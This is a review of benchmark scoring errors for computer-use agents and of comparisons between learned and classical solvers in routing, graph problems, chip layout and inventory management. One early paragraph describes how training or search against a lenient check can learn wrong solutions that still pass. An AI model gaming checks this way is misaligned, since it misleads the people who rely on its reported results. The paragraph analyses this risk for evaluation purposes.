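Many benchmark faults lower agents' scores. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task and the scoring program rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was broken; one OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. If an agent scores 50% and 10.7% of its failures are really successes, its true score is about 55%.

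In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a review of failed runs by GPT-6 Astra found some correct results. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes defects in 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, including memory and disk limits so tight that a correct solution could fail. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's three log analyses, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though it didn't necessarily cause the failure.

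Audits that look only at failures can't show whether benchmarks are more often too strict or too lenient. Zhang, Bai and colleagues checked for both by running the official scoring programs of six benchmarks on solutions whose quality they knew. They found both, but leniency was more common. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the tests gave full marks to an incomplete solution on 36 of 106 tasks. On MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, the scoring program rejected a correct but reworded answer on 47 of 500 tasks. However, many of the test solutions were deliberately wrong, such as a correct patch with one line missing, so the team had more chances to find leniency than strictness.

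Faulty tasks lower agents' scores more than they raise them on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, the two benchmarks with the clearest evidence. When 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI then built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from tasks that passed the screening. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Yet when Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

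The balance can also depend on the agent, because leniency helps weak agents most and strictness hurts strong agents most. Suppose a share a of the tasks accept any wrong solution, a share r reject any right one, and both are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. An agent that can really solve a share p will score

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

With a = 5% and r = 10%, an agent that can solve 20% of the tasks scores 22%, and one that can solve 90% scores 81.5%. The faults inflate scores when p is below a/(a + r), here 33%, and deflate them above that point. As agents improve, the same benchmark can therefore go from overstating their ability to understating it. The faults also shrink the gap between two agents, in this example from 70 points to 59.5.

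The formula assumes that all agents are equally likely to benefit from a lenient check. This assumption fails when reinforcement learning or agent evolution uses that check during training or search. These methods keep whatever scores well, so they can learn to produce wrong solutions that pass, while a simple baseline benefits only by accident. Tuning the baseline or giving it a larger budget would not expose this false gain, so researchers would have to inspect the solutions or score both methods with a different check.

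## Do learned solvers beat classical heuristics at routing, graph problems and chip layout?

Faulty grading matters less in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as routing, scheduling and stocking. Anyone can check the length of a delivery route by adding up the distances between stops, and exact solvers have found the shortest route for many test problems. Programmers have spent decades refining the classical heuristics, and many are free to download. Developers of learned solvers therefore have strong baselines to test against, if they use them.

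### How classical and learned solvers build a tour

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit each of n cities once and return to the start by the shortest possible tour. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours. That is 181,440 for 10 cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. Researchers judge a solver by its optimality gap,

gap = (L − L\*)/L\*

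where L is the length of its tour and L\* is the length of the shortest one. If the shortest tour is 100 km, a tour of 105 km has a gap of 5%.

Most strong heuristics use local search, which improves a complete tour through small changes. The simplest change, 2-opt, removes two legs of the tour and reconnects the pieces the other way. Suppose four cities are the corners of a square with sides of 1 km. A tour that uses both diagonals is 4.83 km long, and replacing the diagonals with the two missing sides shortens it to 4 km. But 2-opt gets stuck once no exchange of two legs helps. LKH, named after Lin, Kernighan and Helsgaun, can exchange more legs at once:

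1. Build a complete tour.
2. Remove a leg and add a different one from the same city, then keep removing and adding legs until the result is a shorter tour or the chain reaches its maximum length.
3. Keep any improvement and repeat until no chain of exchanges helps.
4. Start again from a different tour, and keep the best result overall.

LKH saves time by considering only a short list of promising legs for each city. Concorde, an exact solver, finds a tour and proves that no shorter one exists.

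In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Bello, Pham and colleagues trained a neural network to build tours one city at a time. The network turns each city's coordinates into a list of numbers, then gives every unvisited city a probability of coming next, based on the tour so far. The software picks a city, and the network updates the probabilities for the next choice, until no cities are left. The probability of a whole tour is the product of the probabilities of each choice.

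Training needs no examples of good tours. The network samples a tour of length L, and the software changes the network's weights in proportion to

(b − L) ∇ log p(tour)

where b is a second network's estimate of the expected length for that set of cities, and the gradient ∇ log p(tour) is the direction that makes the sampled tour more likely. Shorter tours than expected become more likely, and longer ones less likely.

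A later solver, described in *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank–Wolfe* (Rafiey, Xu and Karalias, 2026), lets the network output numbers that may not describe a valid tour. It then approximates those numbers with a weighted mix of valid tours and keeps the shortest tour in the mix.

### The first results, next to their own baselines

Bello and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 sets of 100 random cities. The table combines figures from several parts of their paper.

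| Method | Average length | Gap | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, one tour | 8.30 | 6.8% | 0.01 |
| Learned, best of 16 networks | 7.97 | 2.6% | 0.15 |
| Learned, best of 1.28 million samples | 7.88 | 1.4% | 2,640 |
| Learned, with extra training on each problem | 7.83 | 0.8% | 12,000 |
| Simple local search (Google's OR-Tools) | 7.99 | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Guided local search (OR-Tools) | 7.84 | 0.9% | 18 |
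| Guided local search, longer run | 7.77 | 0.0% | 182 |
| LKH | 7.77 | 0.0% | 0.88 |
| Concorde | 7.77 | 0.0% | 0.22 |

The learned solver slightly beat simple local search at a similar speed. But its best result took more than three hours per problem, while Concorde found the optimal tour in less than a quarter of a second. The learned solver ran on a graphics card and the others on ordinary processors, but that can't explain a 55,000-fold difference in time.

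Bello and colleagues mainly wanted a general method, with a network that could find its own heuristics so that people wouldn't have to revise them by hand when the problem changed. They applied the same method to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With 200 items, a network trained beforehand on other knapsack problems averaged a value of 57.10. An untrained network that learned on each problem separately reached the optimal average of 57.45. Picking items by their ratio of value to weight gave 55.42, and random search gave 35.95. These results support generality, but the two baselines were weak, and the paper gives no running times for this problem.

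### Better baselines, including a tuned one

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, identified three weaknesses in earlier comparisons. Many left out the best classical solvers, and almost all used random problems with at most 100 cities. They also ran classical solvers at their default settings, even though the learned solvers' large training set could have been used to tune them.

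Their study covered three kinds of learned solver. POMO builds a tour city by city, DACT learns which changes to make to an existing tour, and NeuroLKH uses a neural network to choose the short list of legs that LKH tries. The classical solvers included LKH and EAX, a genetic algorithm that combines parts of good tours. The next table shows some results on 10,000 random problems with 100 cities.

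| Solver | Gap | Total seconds | Energy (kilojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.3646% | 13 | 2.6 |
| POMO, eight versions of each problem | 0.1278% | 88 | 25.9 |
| DACT | 0.6596% | 6,142 | 1,269 |
| NeuroLKH | 0.0004% | 75 | 9.8 |
| LKH | 0.0044% | 314 | 12.9 |
| EAX | 0.0000% | 598 | 35.1 |

POMO improved greatly on the 2016 results, and its plain form was by far the fastest solver. Its more accurate form was faster than LKH but used twice as much electricity and had a gap 29 times as large. NeuroLKH was both faster and more accurate than LKH, so learning did improve on the classical heuristic in this comparison.

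On larger problems, Liu and colleagues also tuned LKH automatically, which generally took much less time than training a network. The table shows how much of default LKH's gap remained with each approach.

| Test problems | NeuroLKH | Tuned LKH |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random cities | 6% | 2% |
| 500 clustered cities | 42% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 random cities | 12% | 48% |
| 1,000 clustered cities | 99% | 2% |

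NeuroLKH found better tours than default LKH in all four sets, though the improvement in the last was trivial. Against tuned LKH, its advantage vanished in three sets and shrank but remained substantial on 1,000 random cities. NeuroLKH was also nearly ten times slower than tuned LKH on the 500 clustered cities.

Liu and colleagues also tried the same solvers on 30 standard problems with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 cities, including maps of real countries and layouts of drill holes and circuits. EAX did best, finding the optimal tour at least as often as any other solver on 22 of them. NeuroLKH found the optimal tour more often than LKH tuned on the same training problems, which suggests that tuning had fitted LKH too closely to those artificial problems to work as well on unfamiliar ones.

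### Results that depend on the test cases

Learned solvers can fail badly when the test problems differ from the training problems. In *On the Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization Heuristics*, Manchanda, Michel and colleagues (2022) trained a well-known solver on problems with 20 cities. Its optimality gap was 0.08% on new 20-city problems and 22.61% on 100-city problems. A solver trained on evenly scattered cities had a gap of 1.5% on similar maps and 32% when the cities formed three clusters.

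Multiplying every coordinate by ten, as a change of units might, doesn't change which tour is shortest, but it raised one solver's gap from 1.5% to 292%. Rescaling the coordinates first would fix this failure. To address the other failures, Manchanda and colleagues trained the network on many kinds of problem and then adapted it with a few examples of the new kind. The adapted solvers often matched or beat solvers trained for the new problems.

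In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests are unfair to learned solvers. Random cities have no lasting pattern to learn, whereas a delivery company often serves the same customers in different combinations. They created fixed maps of 200 to 10,000 customers and drew 100 customers from a map for each problem, with separate draws for training and testing. All solvers had the same time limits of 0.7, 5 or 50 seconds per problem.

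On the travelling salesman problem, the best learned solvers came close to the classical heuristic LKH but almost never beat it. With evenly scattered cities, the best one trailed LKH by 0.15% after 0.7 seconds and by 0.05% after 50 seconds. A learned solver won only once, by 0.01%, on one clustered map with the shortest time limit.

The team also tested vehicle routing, in which several vehicles with limited capacity serve customers from a depot. HGS, a specialised genetic algorithm, won on six of the seven maps at every time limit. On the seventh, where half the customers formed clusters, after 50 seconds a learned solver called SGBS had found routes 4.2% shorter than HGS's.

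That result needs checking because LKH, which searches very differently, came within 0.2% of HGS on the same problems. For the result to hold, both would have to miss the best routes by about 4% on problems with only 100 customers, although each had 50 seconds. Learned solvers may have found a pattern that both missed, but a difference in how the programs rounded distances, for example, could also produce such a gap. Publishing the routes would let others measure them all with the same program.

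Training on the fixed map didn't always help either. Thyssens and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training, it cut SGBS's gap from 1.5% to 0.8% on one type of travelling salesman map but raised it from 1.3% to 2.5% on another.

### Fair timing

A graphics card can solve hundreds of problems at once. Many earlier studies compared a learned solver's total time on such a card with that of a classical solver working through the same problems on a single processor thread. Liu and colleagues ran the classical solvers on 32 threads instead. When they stopped LKH as soon as its tours were as good as POMO's, it took 263 seconds for the 10,000 problems with 100 cities, 21 times as long as plain POMO. On a single thread, LKH could have taken up to 32 times longer, which would have made POMO appear up to 670 times as fast.

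The running times also leave out training. If training takes T seconds and the learned solver then saves s seconds per problem, it must solve T/s problems to make up the training time. At the speeds above, POMO saves 0.025 seconds per problem, so 100 hours of training would take about 14 million problems to make up. A large delivery company might solve that many, but a factory that plans one route a day never would. This calculation treats an hour on a graphics card as equal to an hour on a 32-thread processor, though their prices may differ.

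An average time per problem is hard to interpret when problems are solved in batches. Min and Gomes (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, trained a network that produces a complete tour in a single step, with no search afterwards. It averaged 0.34 milliseconds per 100-city problem in batches of 512. A whole batch therefore takes about 0.17 seconds, close to the 0.21 seconds that Concorde needed to solve one problem exactly. The network is much faster for 512 problems, but it may save much less time on a single problem.

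The network's tours had a gap of 5.6%, compared with 24.8% for a greedy rule that always goes to the nearest unvisited city. With 500 cities, the gaps were 13.3% and 26.1%. Min and Gomes treat the greedy rule as a diagnostic because a network that beats it without any search must have learned something about the tour as a whole. Their results support the conclusion that this network did.

Min and Gomes's broader claim that such networks can rival hand-designed heuristics is weaker. Running their network many times and keeping the best tour lowered the gap to the optimal tour to 4.4% for 100 cities, in 4.7 milliseconds. In the 2016 study by Bello and colleagues, simple local search reached 2.8% on the same kind of problem in a tenth of a second. POMO, which Min and Gomes didn't include, reached 0.36% in an average of 1.3 milliseconds on an older graphics card. Results for the classical baselines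 also vary between papers. Christofides' heuristic, a textbook method, had a gap of 12% in Min and Gomes's study and 18% in Bello's.

### A greedy algorithm against a graph neural network

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by lines. An independent set is a group of nodes with no line between any two of them, such as a group of radio masts that don't interfere with each other. The task is to find the largest one. A simple greedy algorithm works like this:

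1. Pick the node with the fewest neighbours and add it to the set.
2. Delete that node and its neighbours from the graph.
3. Repeat until no nodes are left.

On a chain of five nodes, this picks the first, third and fifth, which is the best possible answer. Starting with the second node would allow only one more.

In 2022, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber reported that a graph neural network matched or beat existing solvers and could handle graphs with millions of nodes. For finding large independent sets (sets of nodes with no edges between them), they compared it with only one other algorithm, whose running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) tested a greedy algorithm on the same kinds of graph in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*. On graphs where every node had five neighbours, the greedy algorithm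 found sets 6% larger than the network's. With a million nodes, it was more than 10,000 times faster, even though it ran on a laptop.

The greedy algorithm was not a very strong baseline. The best possible sets on these graphs are about 99% of a theoretical upper limit on size. Simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck, reached 98%. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi concluded that the problems were too easy to be a good test, and proposed using random graphs with more than 16 neighbours per node. Boettcher's *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (2022) made a similar criticism of the network's results on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes into two groups with as many lines as possible between them.

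Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, objected that graphs with few edges favour greedy algorithms and that real networks have much more structure. They also changed the type of network layer and increased the penalty for choosing neighbouring nodes. This raised the ratio to about 0.947 on graphs with three neighbours per node, equal to the greedy algorithm, but a small gap remained on graphs with five.

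They also found that much of the running time came from an inefficient check of the finished set. With a simpler check, the network's total time grew as n^0.8, where n is the number of nodes, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy algorithm. The network may still not be faster at any practical size. If the greedy algorithm were still 100 times faster at a million nodes, the graph would have to grow about 500,000-fold before the network matched its speed. The network's running time also can't keep growing more slowly than n forever, because the computer has to read every node.

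The reply shows that the first network was poorly tuned, so the original 6% difference overstated the approach's weakness. But the improved network only matched a greedy algorithm and remained well behind simulated annealing. In a separate reply to Boettcher, Schuetz and colleagues cited later work in which their networks beat greedy algorithms at colouring dense graphs, which have more edges than the graphs first in dispute.

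### Denser graphs and newer networks

*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) tested newer solvers on finding large independent sets in graphs of varying size and density. Each learned solver was trained on 4,000 graphs, usually of the same kind as the test graphs. The main classical baseline was ReduMIS, from the KaMIS package. ReduMIS shrinks the graph by rules and combines local search with an evolutionary algorithm. The table shows the average size of the sets found, where larger is better. The last row uses graphs built to be hard.

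| Nodes | Average neighbours | Greedy | ReduMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 | 311.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 451.9 | 493.1 | 473.3 | 449.0 | 413.4 | 459.6 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 183.6 | 201.5 | 190.8 | 184.0 | 171.4 | 194.1 |
| 800–1,200 | – | 39.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 38.9 |

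ReduMIS won every row using one processor thread, while the learned solvers used powerful graphics cards. Its lead generally grew with density. The earlier reply would suggest the opposite, but these tests used different networks and a different task from colouring. On the hard graphs, all four learned solvers lost even to the greedy algorithm. iSCO, which runs on a graphics card but does not use learning, came closest to ReduMIS.

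Wu and colleagues also found that LTFT, which uses a trained network to pick one node at a time, chose a node with the fewest neighbours in more than 85% of its steps on most of the denser random graphs. It had largely relearned the greedy algorithm, which always picks such a node. The best solvers departed from the greedy rule early on and followed it more closely later.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. The team mostly used default settings for the learned solvers, so tuning might narrow the differences. Some of these solvers ran out of training time, and the team tested DiffUCO on several kinds of graph it hadn't trained on. ReduMIS could run for up to 24 hours, so the results measure the quality of the sets rather than speed. On graphs from real social networks, nearly every method tied, including the greedy algorithm, so those graphs couldn't show whether one solver was better than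 another.

*On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the greedy algorithm does well. Favouring nodes with few neighbours helps at any practical graph size because performance approaches the mathematical limits for very large graphs very slowly, and only at those limits does the algorithm seem to have little advantage over simpler rules. A network that comes close to the theoretical limit may therefore be worse than a greedy algorithm.

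More recent work shows the same gap in quality. *LoRe* (2026), which aims to reduce DIFUSCO's running time and memory use, reports sets of 111 nodes on graphs with 5,000 nodes, compared with 108 for the original DIFUSCO and 157 for KaMIS. LoRe was 7.8 times as fast as DIFUSCO and used a tenth of the memory, but KaMIS still found much larger sets. Developers now also use these baselines to test systems in which language models help write heuristics. *SailSearch* (2026) compares its results with those of thirteen configurations of existing solvers, most of which ran for eight hours.

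### Google's chip layouts

Chip designers have to place large blocks, such as memory, and millions of small logic cells so that the wires between them are short and don't crowd together. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning agent could place the large blocks in under six hours and match or beat human experts. The agent places one block at a time, ordinary software arranges the small cells, and the reward depends on estimates of wire length and crowding. The agent is first trained on other chip designs, a step called pre-training. Google has used the method, later named AlphaChip, in several generations of its AI chips.

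*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the unreleased parts of Google's method and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial design tool generally produced better layouts. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, reviewed this and an earlier unpublished test, and argued that Google's method was worse and slower than existing ones. He also criticised the *Nature* paper for withholding steps and data needed to reproduce it.

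Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the published method. They said Cheng's team had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many of the processes that collect experience and half as many graphics cards, stopped training too early, and tested on designs that used older manufacturing technology. They also noted that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip design software, but Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean have an obvious interest in the method too.

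In 2023, *Nature* added a note warning that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims. In 2024, it published an addendum in which the authors stressed the importance of pre-training and released a network already trained on 20 blocks from Google's chips.

The 2023 tests skipped pre-training, which is a serious flaw when the method is supposed to learn from experience, so their results don't refute the original claim. But the best evidence for that claim comes from private designs, which outsiders can't use to test rival methods. Google's use of the layouts shows that they work, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned classical method would have done worse. A fair test would use modern public designs, adapt the pre-trained agent to them, and give simulated annealing and the commercial tools the same computing budget.

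### Where learning helps

Learned solvers are most useful when someone has to solve many similar problems quickly and can accept slightly worse solutions. For example, POMO was 21 times as fast as LKH at equal quality, even though LKH had 32 threads and stopped as soon as it caught up. This advantage applies to small, random problems, and POMO scaled too poorly for Liu and colleagues to include it in their tests with 500 or more cities. *GraphBench* (2025), a collection of tests for learning on graphs, notes that most learned methods can't match the quality of exact solvers and some classical heuristics but are often much faster.

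The other promising use of learning is inside a classical solver. NeuroLKH uses LKH for the search and learns only which legs to consider. On the 10,000 random problems with 100 cities, it cut LKH's gap by nine tenths and its running time by three quarters. The network's mistakes do limited damage because LKH still checks every change against the length of the tour. Manchanda and colleagues observe that such hybrids tend to perform better on unfamiliar problems than networks that solve the whole problem.

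A network can also shrink a problem before a solver starts. *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set* (2026) trains two networks to merge groups of nodes while keeping several possible choices within each group, and reports finding nearly optimal sets in much less time. For routing, Liu and colleagues suggest combining learning with tuning. NeuroLKH changes only the list of legs, whereas tuning can change much more of LKH's behaviour, so a solver that used both might beat either alone.

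## Do learned policies beat tuned rules at managing stock?

In routing, the planner knows every distance, and the problem is hard because there are so many possible tours. A shop ordering stock has far fewer options but has to choose before it knows the demand. It loses sales if it orders too little and pays to store the surplus if it orders too much. Deliveries also take time, so each order has to allow for goods already on their way.

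### The base-stock rule

The classical solution is the base-stock rule, which sets a target level S. At every review, the shop orders

max(0, S − stock on hand and on order)

If S is 126 and the shop has 70 boxes on the shelf and 30 on the way, it orders 26.

The target has to cover demand over the protection period, which runs until the next order could arrive. Suppose every box of unmet demand costs b and every box left over costs h. Raising S by one box saves b if demand turns out higher than S, and costs h otherwise. At the best S, the expected saving equals the expected cost:

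b × P(demand > S) = h × P(demand ≤ S)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

P(demand ≤ S) = b/(b + h)

If b is 9 and h is 1, the shop should be able to meet all demand 90% of the time. If demand over the protection period is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the level that achieves this is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, or about 126. The table shows the expected cost of other choices.

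| Target level S | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79.8 |
| 110 | 49.6 |
| 120 | 36.7 |
| 126 | 35.1 |
| 140 | 41.7 |

A learned policy with an average cost of 40 would be 19% cheaper than the rule with S at 110, but 14% more expensive than the rule with S at 126.

### Where such rules are optimal

Mathematicians have proved that a base-stock rule is optimal for a single shop if customers wait for out-of-stock goods, every delivery takes the same time and orders carry no fixed charge. With a fixed charge, the best rule has two numbers, such as reordering when stock falls below 20 boxes and filling up to 100. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (Harsha, Jagmohan and colleagues, 2021) lists other cases with a proven optimal rule, such as a chain of warehouses that pass goods along to a single point of sale where customers wait.

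But *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) cites an estimate that only 9 to 22% of shoppers in physical stores will postpone a purchase when an item is out of stock. If sales are lost and deliveries take time, the best order size depends on when each delivery will arrive. The base-stock rule uses only the total stock on hand and on order, so it treats 50 boxes on the shelf like 50 boxes due next month.

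In this "lost sales" problem, base-stock rules are only approximations. They are close to optimal when shortages are very expensive. When deliveries take a very long time, ordering the same amount every time is close to optimal. A capped base-stock rule combines the two ideas by adding a maximum order size. Base-stock rules are also approximations for perishable goods, most networks of warehouses and shops, and most cases of dual sourcing, in which a shop can buy from a cheap, slow supplier or an expensive, fast one.

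For small problems, dynamic programming can find the optimal policy by working out the best order to place for every possible state of the stock. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that dynamic programming generally matched or beat reinforcement learning in its simulations where it was feasible. Longer delivery times and more locations increase the number of states so fast that larger problems need either a rule or a learned policy.

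### A general-purpose algorithm on three classic problems

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (2022), Gijsbrechts, Boute, Van Mieghem and Zhang applied A3C, a general-purpose deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to inventory problems with lost sales, dual sourcing and a multi-level network. Later papers describe A3C's results as about as good as those of established heuristics, though Harsha and colleagues credit it with an improvement in the multi-level network. The baseline for that network may have been weak, because *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Solving Management Problems* (2024) lists what appears to be the same experiment, in which A3C beat base-stock rules with constant target levels.

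The lost sales results are the easiest to judge because the optimal cost is known. Alvo and colleagues compared A3C's published costs with those of a capped base-stock rule and their own learned policy, HDPO. The table shows how far each policy's cost was above the optimum in the six cases that Gijsbrechts and colleagues had tested. Differences below 0.25% are too small to measure because the published optimal costs are rounded.

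| Delivery time | Cost of a lost sale | A3C, best of about 250 settings | Capped base-stock | HDPO, worst of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 4 | 3.2% | under 0.25% | under 0.25% |
| 2 periods | 9 | 4.8% | 0.43% | under 0.25% |
| 3 periods | 4 | 3.0% | 0.67% | under 0.25% |
| 3 periods | 9 | 3.1% | 1.34% | under 0.25% |
| 4 periods | 4 | 6.7% | 1.63% | under 0.25% |
| 4 periods | 9 | 3.4% | 1.04% | under 0.25% |

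A3C did worse than a rule with two parameters in every case, even though Gijsbrechts and colleagues tried about 250 settings per case and the table shows only the best. Alvo and colleagues didn't re-run A3C, and they expect that several algorithms could solve problems this small with enough computing and engineering.

HDPO also trains a neural network, but it makes use of the fact that the arithmetic of stock is known. A3C has to try random variations in its orders and see which ones turn out cheaper. HDPO works like this:

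1. Take a recorded or simulated sequence of demands.
2. Calculate the stock and the total cost that the network's orders would have produced.
3. Use calculus to find how a small change in each of the network's weights would have changed that cost.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the average cost over many sequences, and repeat.

HDPO works only if orders don't affect demand and the cost changes smoothly with the size of an order, which rules out a fixed charge per order. It came within 1% of the optimum after one to eight minutes of training. It still beat the capped rule in most of the six cases, but never by more than about 1.6%.

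The same pattern appears when one warehouse supplies several shops. Alvo and colleagues cite a study by Kaynov and others in which PPO often lost to a classical heuristic on such problems. In a similar but simpler problem, where the warehouse passes everything on at once, HDPO's average cost was at most 0.15% above the optimum. In a harder version with 50 shops and only 16 demand sequences to learn from, an ordinary neural network cost over 22% more than the best policy Alvo and colleagues found. A neural network that used the same weights for every shop stayed within 5% of that policy.

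Learned policies may have a clearer advantage when other people in the supply chain behave unpredictably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Solving Management Problems* describes an agent for the beer game, a classroom exercise in which players order from one another along a supply chain. The agent did better than a base-stock rule when the other players ordered the way real people do.

### Amazon's tests

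*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes DirectBackprop, a method similar to HDPO that was developed at Amazon. The researchers trained it on two years of records, then tested it on the next 19 weeks for 80,000 products. The main baseline was a newsvendor rule, a base-stock rule with a target calculated from costs and a demand forecast. The table shows each policy's earnings for two starting stocks, as a percentage of what a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned.

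| Policy | Starting from the newsvendor's stock | Starting from the actual stock |
|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor rule | 65.5 | 61.6 |
| Rescaled newsvendor rule | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| A3C | 71.2 | 67.8 |
| SAC | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| Random search | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| DirectBackprop | 79.3 | 74.1 |

Madeka and colleagues put DirectBackprop's gain over the newsvendor rule at 23%, though the figures in their table give 21%. The rescaled rule, a stronger baseline, divides the newsvendor's target by the product's expected delivery time and multiplies the result by 2.5, the median delivery time of all products. It recovered 64% of the gain with the first starting stock and 76% with the second, which cut DirectBackprop's lead to 7% and 4%. It also beat A3C and SAC. The 2.5 was not chosen to maximise earnings, so tuning it might have closed more of the gap.

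Random search, the method that Mania and colleagues used to train simulated robots, came within about a point of DirectBackprop with one starting stock and beat it with the other. This weakens the case for DirectBackprop in particular but supports the broader claim that a learned policy can beat these rules.

Amazon also ran a field experiment, which is stronger evidence than a simulation. It randomly assigned 10,000 products to either DirectBackprop or the newsvendor system it was already using. Over 26 weeks, DirectBackprop cut stock by 12%, give or take 6 points, with no significant change in revenue. But the experiment didn't include the rescaled rule, which had also done much better than the newsvendor system in the simulations.

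### Textbook levels and tuned levels

A later Amazon study, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the choice of target level can matter. It applied DirectBackprop to several classic problems with almost no tuning. For perishable goods, it compared DirectBackprop with two versions of the base-stock rule, one using the textbook level for goods that never expire and the other using the best level for each product.

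| Shelf life | Learned policy against the textbook level | Learned policy against the best level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | +23.1% | −0.7% |
| 3 periods | +6.1% | −0.6% |
| 4 periods | +1.9% | −0.6% |
| 7 periods | −0.3% | −0.5% |

With a shelf life of two periods, the learned policy's 23% gain in earnings over the rule vanished once the rule had a suitable stock level. The comparison slightly favoured the tuned rule, because Maggiar and colleagues chose its levels using the test products, while the learned policy had only the last 32 demands for each product. In a simpler problem without expiry dates, estimating demand from those 32 figures made the learned policy 0.4% worse, and it exactly tied with a base-stock rule that had to do the same. With equal information, the learned policy and the tuned rule might therefore perform about equally well on perishable goods too.

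In the lost-sales problem, where customers don't wait for stock, the learned policy beat the textbook base-stock rule by 0.8% with a delivery time of two periods and by 5.7% with seven. It also beat a more refined rule, which sets a separate limit for each stage of the delivery pipeline, by 0.3% to 3.8%. But Maggiar and colleagues set the levels in both rules with a formula that assumes customers wait. When they don't, the formula tends to order too much, because lost sales don't have to be filled later. The levels weren't tuned for this problem, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain against tuned rules.

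They also ran a more closely matched comparison on real sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. Using the same sales history, one network chose orders directly and a similar one forecast demand for a base-stock rule. The direct method earned 0.6% more over 85 weeks, mainly because the rule looks only one period ahead and held too much stock around Christmas.

The learned policies often ended up following the classical rules. In the simplest problem, the network ordered one fewer box for every extra box in stock, as a base-stock rule does, although this rule was not built into its training. It was less reliable in situations that were rare in training. After an earthquake caused sales to spike in the Ecuadorian data, one policy got stuck in a loop of buying more and more stock.

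To prevent this, Maggiar and colleagues penalised the network during training whenever it broke known properties of the optimal policy. For example, an extra box in stock should never increase the order, and should reduce it by at most one box. The penalty mainly prevented rare disasters. With 100 products to learn from, it raised median earnings by 0.7%, and with 10,000 it made no difference.

### DeepStock at Alibaba

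Another approach is to build the base-stock rule into the network. In *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the network sets the target level S, and the software orders S minus the stock on hand and on order. The network could match an ordinary base-stock rule by always giving the same S, but it can also raise S before a promotion or lower it when demand is falling, so in principle it should do at least as well as the fixed rule. Routing programs such as NeuroLKH likewise keep a classical method and learn only part of it.

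A second change helps one network handle both popular and slow-selling products. The network outputs weights for recent sales, forecast sales and a constant, and the software adds up the weighted figures to get the quantity, which the network would otherwise output directly.

Xie and colleagues first tested the base-stock structure on simulated demand. They counted how many settings they had to try before two standard algorithms beat HDPO, also called a "differentiable simulator".

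| Algorithm | Settings tried without the base-stock structure | Settings tried with it |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 17 | 11 |
| PPO | 32 | 7 |

The base-stock structure made tuning much easier, especially for PPO. However, the baseline was another learned policy rather than a tuned rule, and it did badly here. With only ten demand sequences for training and ten for choosing settings, its costs were 45% above the optimum without the base-stock structure and 26% above with it. In a second simulation, which had the same number of sequences but demand that varied more between products, the baseline did best.

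The optimal policy in the first simulation was a base-stock rule with a target that changed over time. PPO's cost was 5.0% above the optimum without the base-stock structure and 3.4% above it with the structure, so learning within the right kind of rule didn't guarantee finding the best version of it. But Xie and colleagues calculated the optimal rule from the true demand distribution and didn't test a rule fitted to the same 20 sequences.

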